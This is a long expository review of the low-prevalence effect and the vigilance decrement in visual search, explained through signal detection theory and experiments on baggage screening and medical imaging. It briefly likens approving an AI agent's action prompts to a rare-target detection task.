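# The low-prevalence effect and the vigilance decrement in detecting rare errors

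## Rare targets, long watches and how detection is measured

An airport screener looks at X-ray images of bags, one after another, and decides whether to let each bag through or have a colleague open it. Nearly every bag is harmless, and the screener's job is to find the few that hold a knife, a gun or a bomb. Psychologists call the thing an observer should catch the *target*, and the share of cases that contain one the *prevalence*. Prevalence is tiny at a checkpoint and also small in breast cancer screening, where Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, puts it at three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America.

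Two effects make people in such jobs miss more targets than they otherwise would. The *low-prevalence effect* is the rise in the share of targets missed when targets become rare. Suppose the screener spends one morning on a training stream in which half the bags hold a weapon, and another morning on a stream in which one bag in 100 does. The screener misses a larger fraction of the weapons in the second stream. In a 2005 laboratory search experiment, summarised in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets at 50% prevalence and 30% at 1% prevalence.

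The *vigilance decrement* is the fall in detection, or the slowing of responses, over the course of a watch. To measure it in baggage screening, researchers would compare a screener's first half hour with the last, using a single stream in which the share of bags with weapons stays the same. Norman Mackworth reported the decline in 1948 in people who watched a clock hand for occasional irregular jumps. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, call it "ubiquitous" in long watches.

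The low-prevalence effect and the vigilance decrement are easy to confuse because a real checkpoint has both rare targets and long shifts. A manager who knows only that screeners missed four of last month's ten test weapons cannot tell which effect was responsible. A remedy for one can also leave the other unchanged. A rest break, for example, does not alter the fact that only one bag in 100 holds a weapon. The laboratory tasks differ as well. Wolfe points out that observers in vigilance experiments look for brief events, which are gone before anyone can check again. A bag image stays on the screen until the screener moves on, so a missed knife remains visible throughout the search.

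A person who answers an AI agent's approval prompts (requests to allow a proposed action) has a task of the same form. Approving means answering "no target" and refusing means answering "target". *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed analysing AI oversight in these terms. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of such prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and most of these prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

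### Hits, misses and false alarms

A yes-or-no check of this kind can end in four ways. Flagging a bag that holds a weapon is a *hit*, and letting it through is a *miss*. Flagging a harmless bag is a *false alarm*, and letting it through is a *correct rejection*. The hit rate is the share of targets that the observer flags, and the miss rate is the share that the observer lets through. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases flagged.

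The two rates have different denominators, which are very unequal when targets are rare. At 1% prevalence, 100 of 10,000 bags hold weapons and 9,900 do not. Even a 5% false-alarm rate then leads to 495 needless searches, about five for every weapon present.

Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, argue that vigilance research has relied too heavily on the share of targets detected, because that share can fall for different reasons. A baggage screener may have become worse at telling a knife from a hairbrush, or may tell them apart as well as before but want more evidence before stopping the belt. Signal detection theory is the standard tool for separating these two explanations.

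### Sensitivity and the criterion

The theory assumes that each bag gives the observer some amount of evidence for a weapon, represented as a point on a line. Bags with weapons give more evidence on average, but both kinds of bag vary, so a coiled cable can look more like a weapon than a knife seen edge-on. Plotting how often each amount of evidence occurs produces two overlapping bell curves, one for harmless bags and one for bags with weapons. In the standard version of the theory, the curves have the same width. The observer chooses a cut-off on the line and flags every bag whose evidence exceeds it.

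Two numbers then describe the observer. *Sensitivity*, or d′ ("dee-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. It captures how well the observer can tell targets from harmless cases, whatever the readiness to say "target". (Doctors use the word differently. In medicine, as Wolfe warns, "sensitivity" means the hit rate.) The *criterion*, or c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. At zero the observer is neutral. A higher value means more reluctance to say "target". Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the formulas for working out both from an observer's record:

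d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a bell curve below which that proportion of the curve lies. The point is measured in standard deviations from the average, and is negative if it lies below the average. Half the curve lies below the average, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation above the average, so z(84%) is about 1, and by symmetry z(16%) is about −1.

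Suppose a screener takes a test of 200 bags, 100 with a weapon and 100 without. On Monday the screener flags 84 of the weapons and 16 of the harmless bags. The z values are 1 and −1, so d′ is 2 and c is 0.

On Tuesday the screener flags 69 weapons and 7 harmless bags, so misses have nearly doubled, from 16 to 31. Since z(69%) is about 0.5 and z(7%) is about −1.5, d′ is still 2 and c is now 0.5. The screener can tell weapons from harmless bags as well as on Monday, but is more reluctant to raise the alarm.

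On Wednesday the screener again flags 69 weapons, but this time also flags 31 harmless bags. The z values are 0.5 and −0.5, so d′ has dropped to 1 and c is back at 0. The screener is no longer reluctant to flag bags, but now finds it harder to tell those with weapons from harmless ones.

Misses alone don't distinguish Tuesday from Wednesday, but false alarms do. They fall when the criterion becomes stricter, as on Tuesday, and rise when sensitivity drops, as on Wednesday. Clearer images would help with the drop in sensitivity, while a screener whose criterion has become stricter needs a reason to flag more bags.

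Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons between search at 40–60% prevalence and search at 1–30%, drawn from 29 publications. When targets were rare, observers were much more reluctant to say "target", a shift in criterion of 1.80 standard deviations. Sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, differed by only 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Smaller studies tended to report the largest shifts in criterion, so the 1.80 may be too high, but the direction is hardly in doubt. Allowing for the variation among studies, Caruso and colleagues expect new experiments to find a shift in the same direction.

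Researchers have disagreed from the start about whether the vigilance decrement reflects a stricter criterion or a loss of sensitivity. Donald Broadbent brought signal detection theory to a symposium on vigilance in 1961. Klein and Feltmate recount that a participant there described observers who, with practice, made more correct detections and fewer false ones, and supposed that they had become stricter. Broadbent replied that more hits together with fewer false alarms mean higher sensitivity (d′), not a stricter criterion. Two years later, Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported that time on watch made the criterion stricter, while J. Mackworth and Taylor reported that it lowered d′. Klein and Feltmate conclude that the criterion often becomes stricter during a watch and that a real loss of sensitivity remains possible in some tasks.

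Part of the difficulty is arithmetical, because observers on long watches make very few false alarms and a rate near zero can barely fall. Say a screener flags 84 of 100 weapons early in a watch and 69 of 100 late in it, and flags none of 100 harmless bags in either period. The z of zero is minus infinity, so researchers commonly count half a false alarm in place of none, as Caruso and colleagues did, which here gives a rate of 0.5%. With that correction, d′ falls from about 3.6 to 3.1 and c rises from about 0.8 to 1.0. A stricter criterion lowers both hits and false alarms, but here there were no false alarms to lower, so the apparent loss of sensitivity could be entirely spurious.

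Lapses of attention can look like duller perception combined with greater caution. Suppose Monday's screener, with d′ at 2 and c at 0, spends a fifth of the watch looking out of the window and flags nothing during that time. The hit rate drops to 67% and the false-alarm rate to 13%, which gives a d′ of about 1.6 and a c of about 0.35, even though the screener is as good as on Monday whenever they are looking. Klein and Feltmate regard such inattention as a third possible cause of the decrement, one that can easily be mistaken for the other two in signal detection measures.

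### How strict an observer ought to be

Whether an observer's reluctance to report a target is a mistake depends on the observer's goal. Given a specific goal, one can calculate the best criterion exactly.

Let p be the prevalence. Flagging a weapon, when the alternative is to let it through, gains the value of a hit and avoids the cost of a miss. Flagging a harmless bag gives up the value of a correct rejection and incurs the cost of a false alarm. The observer should flag a bag when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, given how probable a weapon is in light of both the image and the prevalence. Bayes' rule turns this into a condition on the *likelihood ratio*: how many times more often evidence of this strength comes from a bag with a weapon than from a harmless one. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*,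 set out the result, which in the terms used here is:

likelihood ratio to demand = ((1 − p)/p) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm)/(value of a hit + cost of a miss)

c = ln(likelihood ratio to demand)/d′

Costs are entered as positive numbers, and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm appears because the likelihood ratio grows exponentially along the evidence axis, by a factor of e^d′ for each standard deviation.

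Now suppose that both kinds of error are equally bad and both kinds of correct answer equally good. The second fraction becomes 1, and the ideal observer is simply the one who gets the most answers right. For an observer with a d′ of 2, the formula gives these results:

| Prevalence | Likelihood ratio to demand | Ideal c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
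| 1% | 99 | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 3.45 | 0.7% | 0.0004% |

An observer who maximizes the number of correct decisions misses nine in ten weapons at 1% prevalence and more than 99 in 100 at 0.1%.

The ideal screener misses most of the weapons but makes far fewer errors overall than a neutral one. Of the same 10,000 bags, 100 contain weapons. A neutral screener misses 16 weapons and stops about 1,570 harmless bags, making nearly 1,590 errors. The ideal screener misses 90 weapons and stops about five harmless bags, making about 95 errors. Passing every bag without looking would produce 100 errors, so when accuracy is the goal and weapons are this rare, looking prevents only about five errors.

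A missed bomb is far worse than an unnecessary search, so checkpoints aren't run to maximise the number of correct answers. The second fraction in the formula accounts for this difference. If correct answers carry no value of their own, a neutral criterion at 1% prevalence is right only when a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The multiple is 999 at 0.1% prevalence, and between about 250 and 330 at Wolfe's three or four cancers per 1,000 women. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm and prevalence is 1%, the ideal hit rate is still only 44%.

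Missing rare targets can therefore be a rational response to the wrong incentives. Maniscalco and colleagues argue that a criterion is optimal only for a stated purpose, and what an airport needs may differ from what screeners are rewarded for in their daily work. A screener learns of a false alarm within minutes, when a colleague unpacks the bag and finds nothing while the queue waits. A missed knife usually goes unnoticed because it leaves with its owner. Wolfe makes the same point about patients with missed cancers, who may leave the clinic without anyone knowing there was an error. Observers who learn from such consequences have little reason to believe that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Telling them to concentrate would not correct this, because they may already be concentrating well.

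The more clearly an observer can see what is in a bag, the less the rarity of weapons should affect the decision, because d′ is the divisor in the formula. With equal costs and 1% prevalence, increasing d′ from 2 to 3 raises the ideal hit rate from 10% to 49%, and a d′ of 4 raises it to 80%.

The formula is a benchmark, but it poorly predicts what a particular person will do. People tend to move their criterion in the ideal direction, but not far enough. Locke and Robinson reanalysed an experiment in which listeners told a high tone from a low one and earned four times as much for correctly identifying the high tone. The ideal criterion was about −0.4, which favours answering "high". Volunteers without symptoms of anxiety or low mood averaged −0.13, about a third of the ideal shift. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*,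 also note that people do not easily adjust their criterion to the payoffs an experimenter sets. Real observers at low prevalence may therefore miss far fewer targets than the accuracy-maximising ideal would, and increasing the penalty for a miss may change their behaviour less than the formula implies. In the experiments in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards made people quicker and more accurate at detecting rare targets than equal rewards did, but when reward and prevalence opposed each other, prevalence had the stronger effect.

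## How much rarity raises misses in laboratory search

The 7% and 30% figures come from *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, which Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published in *Nature* in 2005. Volunteers had to say whether each display contained a tool among objects of other kinds. The objects were semi-transparent and lay on a noisy background, so each display looked roughly like a bag under X-rays. When half the displays contained a tool, volunteers missed about 7% of the tools. They missed 16% at 10% prevalence and 30% at 1% prevalence.

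Showing someone 20 targets takes 40 displays at 50% prevalence but 2,000 at 1%. Researchers therefore tend to show each person few targets when prevalence is low. With only 20, one extra miss raises that person's miss rate by five percentage points.

Rarity raised misses more than fourfold, but an observer who simply wanted the most right answers would usually have let them rise further. To make the comparison, suppose the volunteers were neutral at 50% prevalence, with false alarms as common as misses. A 7% rate for both gives a d′ of about 2.95, and the formula for the ideal criterion then predicts the following:

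| Prevalence | Targets people missed | Targets the ideal observer would miss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% | 23% |
| 1% | 30% | 53% |

If their sensitivity stayed constant, the volunteers moved their criterion about three-fifths of the way to the ideal for 1% prevalence. Their new criterion would have been ideal if a miss were about six times as bad as a false alarm.

This comparison depends on the assumed false-alarm rate. If the volunteers raised false alarms on only 1% of tool-free displays at 50% prevalence, they were already too reluctant to report a tool, and the ideal observer at 1% prevalence would miss about 24% of the tools, fewer than they did. Even so, their criterion would have moved only about four-fifths as far as the ideal observer's. So people can adjust less than the ideal observer and still miss more targets.

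### From tools to weapons in bags

*Errors in Low Prevalence Visual Search* (2010), a short summary of a follow-up study, acknowledges that the 2005 task was "quite artificial". For the follow-up, the researchers assembled virtual bags from real X-ray images of weapons and everyday objects. Each bag held 3, 6, 12 or 18 objects, and people searched for guns and knives at a prevalence of either 50% or 1–2%.

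Misses rose again in a full set of baggage experiments that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007 as *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe gives round figures for this kind of test. People miss about 20% of the threats (four) when there are 20 among 40 bags, and about 40% (eight) when the same number are among 1,000 bags.

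When targets were rare, people missed more of them, but they also made fewer false alarms and answered "absent" more quickly. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage search, reports the same pattern across the early experiments on prevalence. Because hits and false alarms had fallen together, as they do when people adopt a stricter criterion for answering "present", Wolfe and colleagues concluded that rarity had not changed people's sensitivity. They called the rise in misses stubborn because most of the remedies they tried failed.

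A thousand bags take far longer to search than 40, so some of the extra misses could come from time on watch and be part of a vigilance decrement. A shorter experiment makes it unlikely that time on watch explains all of them. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, had 141 students look for a rotated T in displays of 24 items, the rest of them misshapen Ls. Each student searched 54 displays at 50% prevalence and 270 at 10%, in random order, with 27 targets in each set. Beforehand, the students practised on 50 displays at the relevant prevalence to get used to it.

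The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate was 56 percentage points at 50% prevalence and 40 points at 10%. False alarms usually fall as targets become rarer, so unless they rose here, the hit rate must have dropped by at least 16 points. The students took just under five seconds, on average, to answer "absent" in the 10% condition, so they spent little more than 20 minutes on all 270 displays.

Peltier and Becker also gave the same students a 15-minute vigilance test, in which they watched a stream of letters for an A followed by an X. Students whose performance held up better from the first quarter of that test to the last did somewhat better in the search for rare Ts, but the correlation was only 0.29, which accounts for about 8% of the variation between students. Their accuracy in the 50% search was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.67. Someone who searches well when targets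 are common will probably search comparatively well when they are rare, but the ability to stay vigilant over a long watch seems to be largely separate.

### Pooling the experiments

The best estimate of the effect's overall size is the criterion shift of 1.80 in the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues. The tasks they pooled ranged from letters on a screen to medical scans, so they converted each result to a common scale called Hedges' *g*. On this scale, the difference between two conditions is divided by the spread among the observers. The 95% confidence interval for the average shift runs from −2.14 to −1.46. (The values are negative because they subtracted the low-prevalence criterion from the medium-prevalence one.)

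The *g* of 1.80 expresses the rise in c in standard deviations of the observers' criteria. If that standard deviation were 0.3, for instance, c would have risen by 0.54. If criteria follow a bell curve, the average person searching for rare targets is more reluctant to say "target" than about 96% of people searching for common ones.

The confidence interval for the small difference in sensitivity ran from −0.11 to 0.37. Even its upper limit is only about a fifth of the shift in criterion. If rarity makes people worse at telling targets from harmless items in a typical search, the effect is very small.

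The size of the criterion shift varies widely between experiments. Caruso and colleagues estimate that nearly two-thirds of the variation in their results reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error. They expect a new experiment to produce a shift between −3.50 and −0.10, or anything from nearly double the average of −1.80 to almost none. A checkpoint manager can be fairly confident that rarity makes screeners more reluctant to report a target, but can't expect the shift at that checkpoint to match the average.

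Twenty-four regressions, 12 for the criterion and 12 for sensitivity, tested what accounts for the variation. Only two gave statistically significant results, one for feedback and one for the size of the drop in prevalence, which ranged from 25 to 48 percentage points across the experiments. Each additional point was associated with a further shift of 0.054, so an experiment that compared 50% with 2% would be expected to show a shift about 1.2 larger than one that compared 50% with 25%. This fits a gradual adjustment to the rate of targets better than an abrupt change once targets count as "rare".

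Caruso and colleagues detected no difference in the criterion shift between professional searchers (radiologists and airport security officers) and novices, between types of image, or between tasks with and without a time limit. An earlier meta-analysis by Horowitz (2017), covering 37 effects from 13 publications, also found a robust shift in criterion with no matching change in sensitivity. But in Horowitz's analysis, the shift varied by type of image and was smaller for simulated baggage and larger for simple shapes.

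The newer analysis is larger, and it accounts for the dependence between results from the same publication, which Horowitz described no procedure for handling. It is therefore the better guide on most points, but not on shapes, where it had too few studies to give a reliable answer. It detected no difference for professionals, which doesn't prove that they are equally affected, but it gives no sign that expertise offers protection.

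Two weaknesses in the evidence could affect the size of the average. Caruso and colleagues identified roughly 140 eligible effects but could use fewer than half of them, because the publications did not report enough data. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, as one would expect if small experiments with unimpressive results had gone unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think it more likely that the small and large studies differed in their tasks, which is possible, but their data can't rule out selective publication.

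### Feedback and the step from laboratory to work

Many of these experiments gave trial-level feedback, telling people after every display whether they had answered correctly. Criterion shifts were 0.97 larger in these experiments than in those without any feedback, a difference more than half the size of the average shift. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 1.86. Also, running 24 regressions at the usual 5% threshold should produce about one significant result by chance alone.

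Still, Caruso and colleagues set out mainly to test the effect of feedback, and they had predicted the direction of the result. Other comparisons support the result. Michael Van Wert and colleagues' 2009 experiments closely resembled the 2007 baggage experiments, but only the 2007 experiments gave feedback after each trial, and the prevalence effect was stronger in those. In a 2024 study by Song and Benjamin Wolfe, people watched for road hazards, and rarity increased misses only when the researchers gave them feedback.

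This is probably because feedback teaches people how rare targets are. At 2% prevalence, a searcher who answers "absent" is told they are right nearly every time, and each confirmation makes it easier to answer "absent" again. Without feedback, the searcher sees only a long run of their own "absent" answers and may wonder whether they are missing targets. In some tasks where people judge one item at a time, this doubt seems to make them *more* willing to say "target" as targets become rare.

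Most people who check for rare targets at work, such as radiologists, are not told after each case whether a target was present. Caruso and colleagues therefore warn that experiments with feedback after every trial may overstate the low-prevalence effect in many workplaces, and this seems right. The 30% and 40% miss rates come from laboratory conditions that may push people towards answering "absent" more strongly than many jobs do.

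A workplace also differs somewhat from a laboratory without feedback. Screeners already know, without feedback, that bombs are rare, and many learn of their false alarms but not of their misses. The meta-analysis had no condition like this, since it compared no feedback with feedback on every trial or with a summary after each block of trials. Learning only of false alarms could plausibly make people stricter about reporting a target than no feedback would. Summaries had no detectable effect on the criterion, but this evidence is thin because all six estimates came from a single publication.

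### Prevalence below 1%

In many of the jobs that motivate this research, targets are rarer than in the experiments. Most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis fell between 2% and 5%. Caruso and colleagues set the bottom of their range at 1% and note that relatively few studies go lower. An obvious deterrent is the number of displays required. To show each student the same 27 targets at 0.3% prevalence, close to the rate in breast cancer screening, Peltier and Becker would have needed 9,000 displays per student instead of 270.

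The estimate for prevalence below 1% therefore depends on how one extends the trend, and two reasonable methods disagree. The meta-analysis fitted a straight line to prevalence in percentage points, so going from 2% to 0.3%, a drop of 1.7 points, adds only about 0.09 to the shift. But the ideal criterion depends on the *odds* of a target, which fall from 1 to 49 to about 1 to 332. For an ideal observer who weighs misses and false alarms equally, the criterion is about 50% higher at 0.3% than at 2%.

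The 2005 results look more like the second pattern. If sensitivity stayed constant, c rose by about 0.48 between 50% and 10% prevalence and by another 0.47 between 10% and 1%. The last nine percentage points had nearly as much effect as the first 40, roughly as expected if people respond to the odds. If c kept rising at that pace, the same volunteers would miss about four in ten targets at 0.3% prevalence, up from three in ten at 1%. The exact figure deserves little weight because it is extrapolated from three averages in one experiment, but the extrapolation is a reason not to assume that the effect levels off at 1%.

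A large dataset from a mobile game suggests a steeper drop for much rarer targets. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs analysed records of players searching bags for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. However, players were looking for 78 kinds of illegal item, and the 1% and 0.15% figures refer to how often each kind appeared, not how often a bag contained anything illegal.

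## Why searchers miss rare targets

A screener who misses a knife may never have looked at it, may have looked at it and mistaken it for a comb, may have recognised it just after pressing the key that clears the bag, or may have been thinking about something else. A count of hits and misses doesn't distinguish these causes, yet each needs a different remedy. Since 2005, researchers have tried to work out which of them become more common when targets are rare.

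### Two thresholds

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner suggested in 2005 that people who keep answering "absent", and keep being right, end their searches sooner and sooner. After the baggage experiments of 2007, Wolfe's group put more weight on a stricter criterion. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, combined both ideas in one model. A search in this model runs as a loop:

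1. The searcher's attention goes to one object, usually one that looks somewhat like the target.
2. The searcher gathers evidence about that object. If the evidence exceeds a criterion, the searcher answers "present" and the search ends.
3. If it doesn't, the urge to give up grows a little. Once it reaches the *quitting threshold*, the searcher answers "absent".
4. Otherwise, attention moves to another object and the loop starts again.

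When targets become rare, the criterion in step 2 rises and the quitting threshold in step 3 falls. Searchers then dismiss more of the targets they look at and stop searching before they reach some of the others.

Hit and false-alarm rates alone can't reliably distinguish these changes. Suppose a bag holds 12 objects and a screener inspects nine of them in random order. The screener recognises 90% of the weapons inspected and mistakes 1% of the harmless objects inspected for weapons. This flags about 70% of the bags with a weapon and 9% of the others. If the same screener stops after six objects, those rates drop to 48% and 6%. The value of c calculated over whole bags rises from about 0.4 to 0.8, even though the screener judges each inspected object exactly as before.

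So shorter searches could explain part of the large criterion shift that Caruso and colleagues found in the pooled experiments. They probably don't explain all of it, because d′ also falls in this example, from about 1.9 to 1.5, and the pooled experiments show no such fall. Response times are a more direct clue, since a screener who inspects fewer objects should answer "absent" sooner.

Wolfe and Van Wert first tested a simpler explanation, that people become quick and careless with whichever answer they give most often. They made targets common instead of rare, putting one in 98% of the simulated bags. False alarms rose, as they should if people now needed less evidence to say "present". But people said "present" no faster than usual, and they became much slower to say "absent", as if reluctant to stop looking for something that was almost certainly there.

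In a second experiment, prevalence rose and fell in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. People adopted a stricter criterion for answering "present" as targets grew rarer and relaxed it as targets became common again. They also answered "absent" faster as targets grew rarer and more slowly as they became common. Sensitivity and the time to answer "present" did not vary with prevalence.

When targets were rare, people became quicker to say "absent" but no slower to say "present". A single decision biased towards "absent" should have slowed the "present" responses, so Wolfe and Van Wert needed a separate quitting threshold. Fatigue doesn't fit the results either, because time on watch only increases, while the criterion moved in both directions.

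People seem to set the quitting threshold partly by how long targets usually take to find. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, the experimenters tracked people's eyes and secretly added a target to the display partway through a search. In a two-second condition, people gave up on target-free displays more than three seconds (25%) sooner than in a control experiment. They also inspected fewer items before giving up than in a four-second condition.

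That experiment concerned the timing of targets, not their rarity, but it suggests how people searching for rare things could be misled. If they quit early, they find only the targets that turn up quickly, and may conclude that quick searches are good enough.

### Keys pressed too soon

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff proposed that many searchers notice the rare target but press "absent" before they can stop themselves. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes, birds, fruit and vegetables. Ten of them could press a key during the next display to reverse their last answer. The experimenters gave no feedback, so people had to notice their mistakes on their own.

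The miss rates were:

| Prevalence | People without the correction key | People with the key, before corrections | The same people, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Each person saw 20 tools at 2% prevalence, so the ten people with the key saw 200 in total. They missed about 54 at first, then used the key to correct about 34 of those misses. Of all corrections, 94% fixed a miss. People without the key responded about 0.16 seconds more slowly just after a miss than just before it, which suggests that they too sometimes knew they had made an error.

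Fleck and Mitroff went too far in concluding that prevalence doesn't affect errors when people can correct themselves. Misses after correction still rose from 4% to 10%, and an experiment with ten people in the group could easily fail to detect a real increase of that size.

In 2009, Van Wert, Wolfe and Horowitz responded by testing people on harder searches through simulated baggage. People could again correct their answers, but they still missed a larger share of rare targets than of common ones. A correction key only helps searchers who realise they missed something. They can realise this within a second after missing a hammer among birds and fruit, but they may never notice a knife under a tangle of cables.

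Hasty key presses probably explain many misses in quick, easy tasks but few in slow, difficult ones. Fleck and Mitroff themselves doubted that such haste explains missed tumours, noting that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while people in their experiment averaged less than three seconds per display. Airport screeners, at three to five seconds per bag, work much closer to the laboratory pace.

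### Targets never inspected and targets not recognised

Eye tracking shows whether a searcher ever looked at the target. Peltier and Becker used it in 2016, in a search with 10% prevalence. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) report in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* that searchers had never inspected the target in 76% of the misses. In the other 24%, they had looked at the target but didn't report it. People also inspected fewer items before answering "absent" when targets were rare.

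The 76% figure doesn't show that early quitting is the main cause. It covers every miss at low prevalence, including those that people would have made had targets been common, and not just the extra misses that rarity produces. People may also have left targets uninspected because their attention went to the wrong objects, rather than because they stopped searching too soon.

The same eye-tracking data contain signs of a stricter criterion. When targets were rare, people looked at each harmless item for less time and at each target for longer. They seemed to start by assuming an item was harmless, which would make them quicker to dismiss harmless items and slower to accept targets.

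Michael Hout and colleagues had already found both kinds of failure in 2015. To isolate failures of recognition, they removed the reason to quit early by having people look for more than one target. Some targets appeared more often than others, but the overall chance of finding something stayed the same. People still missed more of the rarer targets. When they looked at one, they took longer to identify it and were more likely to dismiss it as harmless. The effect also appeared when the researchers showed items in a rapid stream, where nobody could end a search early.

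### Moving displays with nothing to quit

Becker and colleagues extended this work in their 2024 experiments. Sonar operators and people monitoring surveillance video watch a continuous display rather than finishing one image and calling up the next. They respond only when they see a target, so they have no "absent" answer to give too soon. If most misses come from early quitting, rarity should matter much less in a display like this.

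The first experiment used data from 193 people, who searched online for a T or an L among misshapen Ls. Some saw 240 still displays for six seconds each. Others watched a 24-minute animation in which 24 items were always drifting across the screen, and pressed a key whenever they spotted a target. A target was present in either 40% or 10% of the six-second periods.

People detected 48.4% of targets at the higher prevalence and 43.5% at the lower one. The drop was about four percentage points for still displays and six for moving ones, so removing the chance to quit didn't shrink it. In a second experiment, people looked for both letters at once, one at 40% prevalence and the other at 10%. Their detection rate was again about five percentage points lower for the rarer letter, and the gap was similar in both kinds of display.

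Becker and colleagues explain the results by how the visual system selects items for close inspection. It roughly compares everything on the screen with the target, and only items that pass an *activation threshold* get a closer look. If rarity raises that threshold, more targets go uninspected however long the search lasts. This would also explain how searchers can leave targets uninspected even when they don't quit early.

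Their title rules out quitting thresholds, but the experiments are a weaker test than it implies. Pressing "absent" did not end a still display, which stayed on the screen for the full six seconds. People therefore couldn't speed up the session by quitting early, and the still displays may have lost much of their usual quitting effect too. (People did answer "absent" about a quarter of a second sooner when targets were rare.)

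The comparison is also imprecise. By a rough calculation from the reported statistics, the difference between still and moving displays is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way. Rarity could have had half or twice as much effect on the moving displays as on the still ones without the experiment detecting a difference. But people missed targets more often when they were rare, even when there was no search to quit, so early quitting cannot be the only cause.

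Continuous displays probably remove another source of error. A screener who has searched a bag and remains unsure may guess that it is harmless because most bags have been. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* distinguishes such guesses about a whole trial from decisions about each inspected item. Someone watching a continuous stream has no separate trials to guess about. That may be why changing the rate of targets had no detectable effect on false alarms in the paper's experiments, although it usually does in searches with separate trials.

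### Mind wandering

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) make the more radical claim that searchers miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. They analysed data from 60 people, each of whom searched 1,420 displays for a coloured T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for 27 people and in half of them for the other 33. After a quarter of the displays, people were asked whether they had just been thinking about the search or something else. They received no feedback on their accuracy.

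People were less accurate on displays where they reported that their minds had wandered. For displays that contained a target, the statistical model that best predicted accuracy included mind wandering but not prevalence. Dewis and colleagues infer that mind wandering accounts for most of the low-prevalence effect. They think rarity probably raises misses partly by making minds wander and partly in more direct ways.

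Mind wandering can explain the low-prevalence effect only if rarity makes minds wander, and the evidence for that is shaky. When a display contained a target, the group that saw targets on 10% of displays reported more mind wandering than the group that saw them on 50%, but the groups did not clearly differ when there was no target. Target-free displays made up nine-tenths of the 10% group's session, so if long runs of them made people bored and distracted, the difference should have been clear on those displays. The best model for accuracy on target displays also had no link from prevalence to mind wandering. Without that link, mind wandering can cause misses, but it can't explain why people miss more targets when targets are rare.

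More mind wandering could add to the misses, but it would work against the faster "absent" answers and fewer false alarms that usually come with rare targets. The 10% group showed both of these changes. When their minds wandered, however, people answered "absent" more slowly and raised more false alarms.

The good fit of the models without prevalence is only limited evidence that prevalence doesn't matter. Each model gave every participant a personal baseline for accuracy, and each participant searched at only one prevalence. If people in the 10% group found fewer targets, their lower baselines could account for much of the difference, so a model could fit well without including prevalence. In the full model, which included both factors, prevalence still had a clear separate effect on the share of targets people found.

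The link between mind wandering and misses is also only a correlation. Nobody controlled when minds wandered, so tiredness or lack of interest could have caused both. People also described their thoughts only after answering, so someone who suspected a mistake might have blamed it on inattention. Dewis and colleagues withheld feedback to prevent this, but the people in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment often knew they had missed a target without anyone telling them.

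A better test would reduce mind wandering directly and measure whether the gap in miss rates between rare and common targets narrows. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* comes closer to this, since the effect shrank with intrinsic motivation. But motivated people may also search for longer, so early quitting could explain the result equally well.

The data from Dewis and colleagues support treating mind wandering as a source of misses in general, but they don't support the title's claim that it is the main reason people miss rare targets. Dewis and colleagues point out that their frequent questions may have pulled people's attention back to the search, in which case minds would wander more in ordinary work. Mind wandering is also a suspected cause of the vigilance decrement, but the study compared groups at different prevalences, not early trials with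 late ones.

### What each cause implies for a remedy

Letting searchers undo their last answer is the obvious remedy for hasty key presses. Fleck and Mitroff suggest letting baggage screeners rewind the belt. Such corrections should help most in quick checks where people recognise most targets on sight, and do little for well-hidden targets.

Early quitting calls for more thorough searches, but these are hard to bring about, and extra time is of limited use when searchers think there is nothing to find. When Wolfe's group penalised very fast answers in 2007, miss rates stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people might simply have waited before starting to search. Other researchers used eye trackers to show searchers which parts of a display they hadn't yet looked at. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that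 this did not make searches more thorough or reduce the low-prevalence effect.

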